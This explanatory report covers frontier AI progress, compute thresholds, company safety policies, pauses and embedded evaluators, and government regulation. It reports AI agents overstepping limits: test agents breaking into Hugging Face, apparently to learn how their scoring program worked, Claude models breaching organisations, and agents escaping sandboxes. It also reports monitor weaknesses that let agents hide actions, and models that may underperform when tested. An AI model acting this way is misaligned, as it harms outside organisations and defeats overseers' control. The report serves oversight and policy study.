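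Quiet periods are also common. In mid-August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused", although the companies had made no formal agreement. No public model had set a record since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. But that lull began before the pauses, and a longer one had occurred between December 2024 and March 2025. Astra's score in September was slightly above the trend.

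A pause may do little to delay or speed up the models released after it. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* dates Anthropic's new model to 9 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates OpenAI's to 17 November. Either company might have done most of the training before it paused, or the pause might have delayed its release by a month. The indices cover public models, so they also don't show any slowdown or acceleration in models that companies keep private.

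The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo runs, makes its forecasts on the condition that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts don't include the chance that a government or company will intervene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a forecast gives a 50 percent chance of some capability by 2030, and that there is a 40 percent chance of an intervention that would reduce this to 20 percent. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or 38 percent. The 50 percent figure isn't proof that policy will fail, because it assumes that no one intervenes.

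### How long a capability stays with its first owners

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. For example, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, a level the closed model GPT-5.4 Pro had first passed in March. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

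The lag of open models depends on what is measured. In cybersecurity it was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Comparisons on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, suggest that public tests understate the lag in general capability by almost half, though some of the difference may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly.

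The best open-weight model in that cybersecurity comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch's researchers used it on security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

Capability also spreads as reproducing it takes less computation. Estimates of how much the training computation needed for a given capability falls each year range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60. The highest estimates compare the first model to reach some level with smaller models that match it later. Those smaller models may have learned from stronger ones or may reason for longer when people use them, so they don't necessarily reflect better training methods. This matters less to a regulator than to a researcher, because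 the capability is available either way.

### What this does to compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. The European Union uses 10^25 operations, and California and New York use 10^26. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. If efficiency improves *g* times a year, the time until it takes only a tenth as much is

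*t* = log 10 / log *g*.

| Yearly gain | Time until the capability falls below 10^25 | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

A legislature that takes two years to revise a threshold would finish just in time at the slowest of these rates and far too late at the fastest. Chips also get cheaper. If the gain is 3 times a year and chips improve 1.49 times a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.1 million in three years.

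How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. If a regulator wants to know when some company first reaches a new capability, a fixed threshold can work for a long time, because companies that train on a very large scale have mostly been the first to reach new capabilities. If the aim is to control everyone who has the capability, the threshold fails as soon as developers can reach that capability with training that falls below it.

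A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch had counted over 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary products, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that reproduce last year's dangerous capability. Lowering it every year to match threefold annual efficiency gains would take it from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^22 after five years, which would cover large numbers of small developers whose models do nothing alarming.

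Reasoning at run time further weakens the connection between training computation and capability. A developer can train a model below the threshold, then let it reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. Neither adds to the training total. The extra computation costs money each time, so it helps a company with a data centre more than someone with one graphics card. But a developer can use the resulting answers to train a smaller model, which then needs less reasoning to do the same work.

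### Triggers based on capability or on the company

Regulators could instead apply duties to any model that shows a certain capability in testing, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. This trigger would apply however little computation the model used. But somebody has to test the model first, and a developer may not know that it needs testing. The results could also understate what the model can do, either because it recognises the test and underperforms or because the developer would rather not find out and tests it poorly. A low compute threshold could help if it required only a quick test, with heavier duties for the models that do well on it.

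In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. People often express this loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had eight equally likely options. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supported shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits.

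Loss reflects improvements in training methods, since it measures the result and not the computation used. But it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two are 27 points apart on Epoch's index, so a limit based on loss alone would have missed almost three years of progress. Companies also divide text into pieces differently and test on different material, so their loss figures aren't directly comparable.

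A company-based trigger applies to every firm that spends more than a certain amount on developing AI. It can cover models that the firm never releases, and an efficient training run doesn't exempt a firm whose total budget is large. The trigger works best when frontier development is expensive, and it is getting more expensive every year. It doesn't cover a small firm that modifies a downloaded model, or a developer in a country without such a rule.

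### Tools that weaken with time

The formula for thresholds also gives a rough idea of what export controls can achieve. If a country has a tenth of its rival's training computation but is otherwise equal, it reaches the same capability 2.1 years later when efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and 0.6 years later when it improves 60-fold. The delay lasts as long as the gap in computation does, so export controls can keep a country behind the frontier for many years, though they can't keep any particular capability from it for long. Distillation shortens the delay further.

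Restrictions on who may use a model lose their effect in a similar way. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, which has advanced cybersecurity skills, only to selected organisations, and gives the public Fable 5.2, the same model with strict safeguards. If open-weight models stay 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, defenders have about that long to use the restricted version before an open-weight model can do much the same. The value of the restriction depends mostly on whether they repair their systems in that time.

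Duties on large developers to report incidents, admit inspectors and protect employees who raise concerns should remain useful for longer, because they apply to each new frontier model. But they cover only the newest capabilities, and only while a few identifiable companies produce them. For capabilities that have already spread, the more durable tools don't depend on controlling the model. A firm that makes DNA to order can screen customers' requests without knowing which AI system helped design the sequences. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, can shorten the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users, which protects them from attacks that use GLM-5.3 however many people have a copy of the model.

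## What AI developers did when safety commitments and competition conflicted

Before governments placed duties like these on large developers, some wrote rules for themselves. If a company promises to stop at a certain level of danger, anyone can later compare that promise with what the company did when stopping would have been expensive.

Following one company over several years shows whether its conduct changed as competition grew, but its models and its knowledge also changed in those years. Comparing several companies in the same month holds competition roughly constant, so differences between them are more likely to come from the people in charge. Neither method is an experiment, and the companies themselves supplied most of the facts for both.

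### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then rules, in September 2023. If a model became good enough at helping people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready. If it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

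Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 but kept the promise. It would now test its models thoroughly every six months instead of every three, or sooner if their effective computation had grown fourfold. A model that showed an early ability to copy itself and operate unaided would get more tests, not automatically stricter safeguards. But Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It gave technical reasons for the changes, so the revision is poor evidence that competition was weakening the policy.

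To meet the standard it had promised, Anthropic developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025, although it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold requiring them. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described the burden of these safeguards on its operations as "reasonable". It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Anthropic credits its own influence for this, but its rivals were under pressure from the same governments and might have written such frameworks anyway.

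Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

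The announcement published the same day gives a somewhat different explanation, based on three difficulties: nobody could tell for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold, the American political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could implement some of the safeguards for stronger models. For instance, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and by the time a slower laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic would have faced this uncertainty even without rivals.

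Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise to pause because it expected competition to make pausing harmful. Since the promise had never required it to pause, we can't tell from the record whether Anthropic would have kept it.

According to Semafor's critical headline, the company loosened its rules to avoid slowing down. A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied up because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens, and a company's promise to stop is likewise most valuable when the company would rather continue.

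Anthropic's best defence is that it could have kept the promise in name only. Its policy had never defined the safeguards for its higher levels in detail, so it could have written easy ones and declared itself compliant. The company says it considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the policy's intent. Admitting that it might not stop was more honest, and gave governments a clearer warning that they couldn't rely on one company's restraint.

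Some promises to delay remain for models that could produce two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. The table summarizes these promises. Its last row is an inference from the cases the policy leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead |
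| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless rival is close behind | None |

The best OpenAI and Anthropic models were so close in September 2026 that the first row would have been hard to apply. The fourth row describes the situation in which the public would most want somebody to stop, but where one company stopping alone might do the least good.

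Anthropic can also rewrite these promises. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026, as many as Anthropic had made in the previous two and a half years. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change every few months, but it gives rivals little reason to slow down in response, as they might if Anthropic couldn't withdraw its commitments.

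### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a provision about rival developers to its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development as well for models that reach "Critical". Under the new provision, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision.

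The full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is narrower than the line alone. To lower its own safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a system and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of ten and the careless rival's score 3. The last condition lets OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above 3. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful company would set the minimum for all. The condition about overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The more dangerous the rival's system already is, the easier it is to argue that another weakly protected model adds little risk.

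Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers, among other factors, the existing risk from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The duty to announce an adjustment doesn't obviously apply to that ordinary judgement, so outsiders might never learn how much a competitor's release had affected it.

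From April 2025 to February 2026, OpenAI's safety rules could change if rivals were careless, while Anthropic's, by its own later description, required safeguards whatever other companies did. This difference shows that competition did not lead both companies to the same policy. Anthropic then adopted rules that also depended on its rivals. The two policies still differ, because Anthropic promises to use a clear lead to work on safety and OpenAI's clause makes no such promise.

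### From Hugging Face to the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked.

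Outsiders learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had been unable to notice the intrusion or unwilling to announce it, the public would have depended on OpenAI to report on itself.

Anthropic's disclosures followed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called these incidents less severe than OpenAI's, which seems right given the numbers of agents involved, though he isn't a neutral judge.

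OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, TIME, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* describes the August measures as narrower. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
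|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for its latest models | Two weeks (announced 18 August) |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks (disclosed 31 August) |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outside partners | No length given (disclosed 31 August) |
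| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |

None of these was a general halt. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, soon after its August pause. Even so, the two companies stopped planned work within weeks of each other, and no law required them to.

OpenAI paused training in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from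 its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. OpenAI therefore judged for itself whether it was safe to resume training.

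### GPT-6.1 Astra

While that pause was in force, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It did so after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is the best single example supporting the view that a developer can put safety ahead of competition. The model was nearly ready for sale, and a rival with almost equal models stood to gain customers. But a company selling agents that act outside their instructions also risks lawsuits and angry customers, so release may not have been in its commercial interest. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra, then the highest scorer on Epoch's index, less than four weeks before the news, so it could wait more easily than a company with nothing new to sell.

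The delay seems to have been short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new model than they would have with an October launch. The public record doesn't show whether the later model was a repaired version of the earlier one or a separate project. OpenAI gave up a few weeks of sales if it was a repaired version, but may have discarded much more work if it was a separate project.

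### Amodei's essay and the pledges that followed

Amodei changed his public position during 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised the essay for affirming a commitment to racing and for "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless". On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

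He gave two reasons for the change. Progress had sped up greatly since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together to the point of sacrificing themselves for the group. He worried that in six to twelve months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

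Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone in interesting ways, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models offer plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, slowing down becomes more valuable as models become more capable, which gives even developers who have always cared about safety a reason to wait. The argument also serves the interests of his company, which spent those years growing.

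Employees had also pressed the matter. Amodei's phrase is the title of an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and his essay links to the letter's website. Researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Amodei doesn't name the letter or the departures among his reasons, so it isn't clear how much they influenced him. Either way, two-player models of the race leave out this kind of pressure from employees.

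The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, whatever others did, but not to slowing down alone. This kept the division in its February policy between easier measures, which it would take alone, and harder ones, which it would take only together with its rivals.

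Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He promised to give evaluators the same employee-like access. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

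Sceptics suspected a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might please investors. Alberto mentions this reading but takes the essay at face value, because he thinks he can find weaknesses in it without doubting Amodei's sincerity. A company can have a commercial motive for saying something true, so what each company did next is a better check on the pledges.

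### Two versions of the same pledge

On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November, 65 days after the essay, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Details of Anthropic's arrangement come from a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI's terms come partly from a statement by Apollo, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and partly from researchers who spoke to NPR for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

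| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | Each organisation has a set topic. METR studies the largest reinforcement learning run and the monitors |
| Talking to staff | The company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who aren't on an approved list |
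| Internal tools | Roughly those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, code, data and monitoring systems, but not the internal messaging service |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block METR's findings, but can remove narrow categories such as customer data | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

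Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well, but he concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She values these conversations because employees can point out what evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list.

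OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious, or at least to want control. CNBC reported in October that the company had fired three employees over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, lead authors on the 2025 paper about monitoring models' written reasoning, believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, an approved list will hinder evaluators more than it appears to.

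ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI admitted to acting under political pressure, but it quotes only OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed this voluntary agreement in September. Mowshowitz thinks it telling that OpenAI cited the Accord instead of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

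These two programmes offer the cleanest comparison between companies in the record. Both chief executives made the same promise in an exchange over a single weekend, their models were almost equally capable, and METR works for both programmes, so a difference in evaluators can't explain the difference in METR's terms. But the companies' legal positions differed. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and a company that expects lawsuits may not want outsiders reading its staff's messages. Still, much of the difference in terms probably came from a decision about how much to let outsiders see.

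Neither arrangement is fully independent, because the companies choose the evaluators and write the terms. Nobody has decided who should pay for such work in the long run. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares. METR's right to describe what Anthropic removes from its reports is a useful protection, because readers will at least know that something is missing.

### Meta, Google and xAI

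Less is recorded about what the other large American developers did. Google, Meta and xAI promised independent evaluation when they signed the Accord. Google DeepMind had adopted a safety framework soon after Anthropic's first policy. Early in 2026 its chief executive, like Amodei, suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

Musk supported the essay but named no measure that xAI would take, and the company had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), so OpenAI was not the only company to hold a model back. Zuckerberg's position is consistent, because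 a chief executive can believe that each company should delay when its own tests go badly and that the industry doesn't need to slow down together.

The companies' statements after September differed more than their competitive positions would suggest, but statements are easy to make. A fair comparison of conduct would require knowing what Google, Meta and xAI stopped doing after similar findings, and for how long. Those three may have had fewer incidents or disclosed fewer of them, and a company that looks for problems and reports them will appear worse than one that does neither.

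### Forced pauses or free decisions

On a structural reading, which much of the record fits, the incidents forced brief pauses and then competition resumed. The pauses followed public embarrassment, lasted weeks, and ended before outsiders had verified the repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November. That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If careful executives at different companies all pause for only a few weeks after a scandal, it hardly matters which of them is in charge.

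That reading explains the pauses better than it explains what the companies did afterwards. Competition did not require Anthropic to give METR staff laptops and desks, or OpenAI to keep its assessors out of its messaging service. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because OpenAI's lead and legal exposure both made it easier.

Amodei rejects the structural view of risk. In his November essay he writes that the size of the risk depends on what builders and societies do, and that people are wrong to imagine AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also describes how competition can improve oversight. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies soon become more interested in that practice. Good researchers are scarce,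 so their preferences put pressure on employers much as customers' preferences do.

The mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't count cases. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he doesn't say how much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI in order to lead on safety, so its example encourages rivals to do both. He doubts that this is worthwhile if even the best company's precautions fall far short. He also suspects that candidates may cite whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

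Some of the evidence that would distinguish the two readings is inside the companies. Minutes of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra could show whether anyone argued for releasing it and what OpenAI expected to lose. If everyone agreed that the model was unsellable, the case is weak evidence that safety won over competition. The documents behind the restart on 1 October could show whether OpenAI had set its conditions for resuming beforehand or settled on them as the delay grew.

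Future conduct would be more informative. If a company paused for safety without a preceding scandal, while a careless rival was close behind, that would be strong evidence for choice, because Anthropic's own policy makes no commitment for that situation. Embedded evaluators offer an earlier test. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027, when public attention may have moved elsewhere. If OpenAI then widens the access, its description of the pilot as a beginning will be more credible. If OpenAI and Anthropic both narrow access at the same time, competition or fading public pressure is the more likely explanation. If Anthropic keeps METR's access unchanged and OpenAI cuts Apollo's, the difference will be hard to attribute to competition, because both companies face it.

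## What governments did with the same technology

Apollo can assess OpenAI's models only while OpenAI gives it access. A law can require that access, but governments disagree about whether to pass one. They all faced the same models at about the same time, so the capability trend alone can't explain why their rules differ. Differences in wealth, legal tradition or the result of the last election might explain it.

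### Who requires what

The table gives the main duty that each government places on developers of the most capable models.

| Government | Main duty | From | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or pay up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | European Parliament and member governments |
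| United States (federal) | None by law; a voluntary accord on internal and outside auditors | September 2026 | President Trump and six companies |
| California | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Legislature and Governor Newsom |
| New York | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | January 2027 | Legislature and Governor Hochul |
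| United Kingdom | None by law; AISI tests models by agreement | | Successive governments |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public | August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies |

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act barely mentioned general-purpose models. Legislators added most of the duties for these models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral, but they gave way in the final negotiations.

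Other parts of the Act have been delayed, including duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applicants, which were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The lack of finished technical standards for companies was a real obstacle, but legislators could have kept the date and told regulators to be lenient at first. The Commission still gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

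Britain has some of the best model testers in the world, but no law requires any developer to give them access to its models. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Labour won that election, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

China has required checks before release since 2023 while trying to catch up with the United States, which is evidence against the idea that rivalry rules out such checks. However, they mainly concern what a chatbot tells the public. The final rules were softer than the draft from a few months earlier, and they exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can build and use a dangerous model internally without this assessment. A government may also accept a commercial cost to control political speech that it wouldn't accept to prevent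 an accident.

### Eight countries and three conditions

Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, tried to explain why some central governments run AI policy themselves while others share the work with local governments, companies and other groups. They compared the laws and policies in force in eight countries in December 2024, and expected income per person, research capacity and the level of ethical risk to matter.

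They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases. It gives each country a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in sets such as "strong research capacity". A condition is sufficient for an outcome if countries almost always belong to the outcome set at least as strongly as they belong to the condition set. If *x* is a country's membership in the condition and *y* its membership in the outcome, then

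consistency = (sum of the smaller of *x* and *y*) / (sum of *x*).

| Country | Strong research capacity (*x*) | Decentralised governance (*y*) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| France | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Brazil | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
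| Russia | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 3.38 | 3.76 | 2.91 |

The consistency is 0.86 (2.91/3.38), and most of the shortfall comes from Singapore, which does a lot of research but centralises AI policy. Sun and Chen found that high income combined with strong research capacity leads to decentralised governance. Weak research capacity leads to centralised governance if the country is also rich or has high ethical risk. They conclude that income and research capacity generally outweigh ethical risk.

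The study's findings about centralised governance held in its robustness test, but its result about decentralised governance did not. When the study raised the required consistency from 0.80 to 0.85, high income and strong research were no longer enough, and a country also needed high ethical risk. Only the United States and China then fit the description. Germany and Singapore, which had only just counted as strong in research, no longer did.

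Income can't explain much here either, because seven of the eight countries count as more rich than not, including Russia, which has the most centralised governance.

The study also ranks China as the most decentralised of the eight countries, ahead of the United States. This ranking reflects what Sun and Chen counted, including local AI policies, open models and developer communities. A big country tends to have more of each, and also more of the articles, patents and supercomputers that make up most of the research measure. Size may therefore explain part of the link between research and decentralisation. The decentralisation score measures who governs AI, not how strictly they govern it. Germany scores 0.69 and France 0.52, even though both are subject to the EU's AI Act.

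Interviews can give a closer view of how decisions are made. Gherhes and colleagues, who compared Canada and China, argue that countries develop different "varieties" of AI because institutions and the people in them keep changing each other. By institutions they mean laws, funding schemes, and unwritten customs and attitudes. How firmly these are established affects how easily people can change them. A new technology often arrives before there are any rules for it, and whoever sets the first ones has unusual influence over what comes next.

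That idea is useful, but the two countries were chosen as contrasting examples, and the outcome studied was how each develops and sells AI. Nobody seems to have studied oversight in the same way.

### One president and fifty states

American federal policy fits the idea about gaps quite well. Congress has passed hardly any law on frontier AI, so presidents have acted by executive order. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The models and the Chinese competition had not changed since the day before, so the change of president explains the change of policy.

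The states began to fill the gap, and the administration has tried to stop them. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI rules, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

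An executive order can't repeal a state law. Governor Hochul signed New York's law later that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

In 2024 California's Governor Newsom vetoed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill, also by Wiener, that relies on published plans and incident reports. The veto delayed Californian oversight by about a year and changed its form, although it's hard to say how much the veto reflected his own judgement and how much it reflected pressure from the companies.

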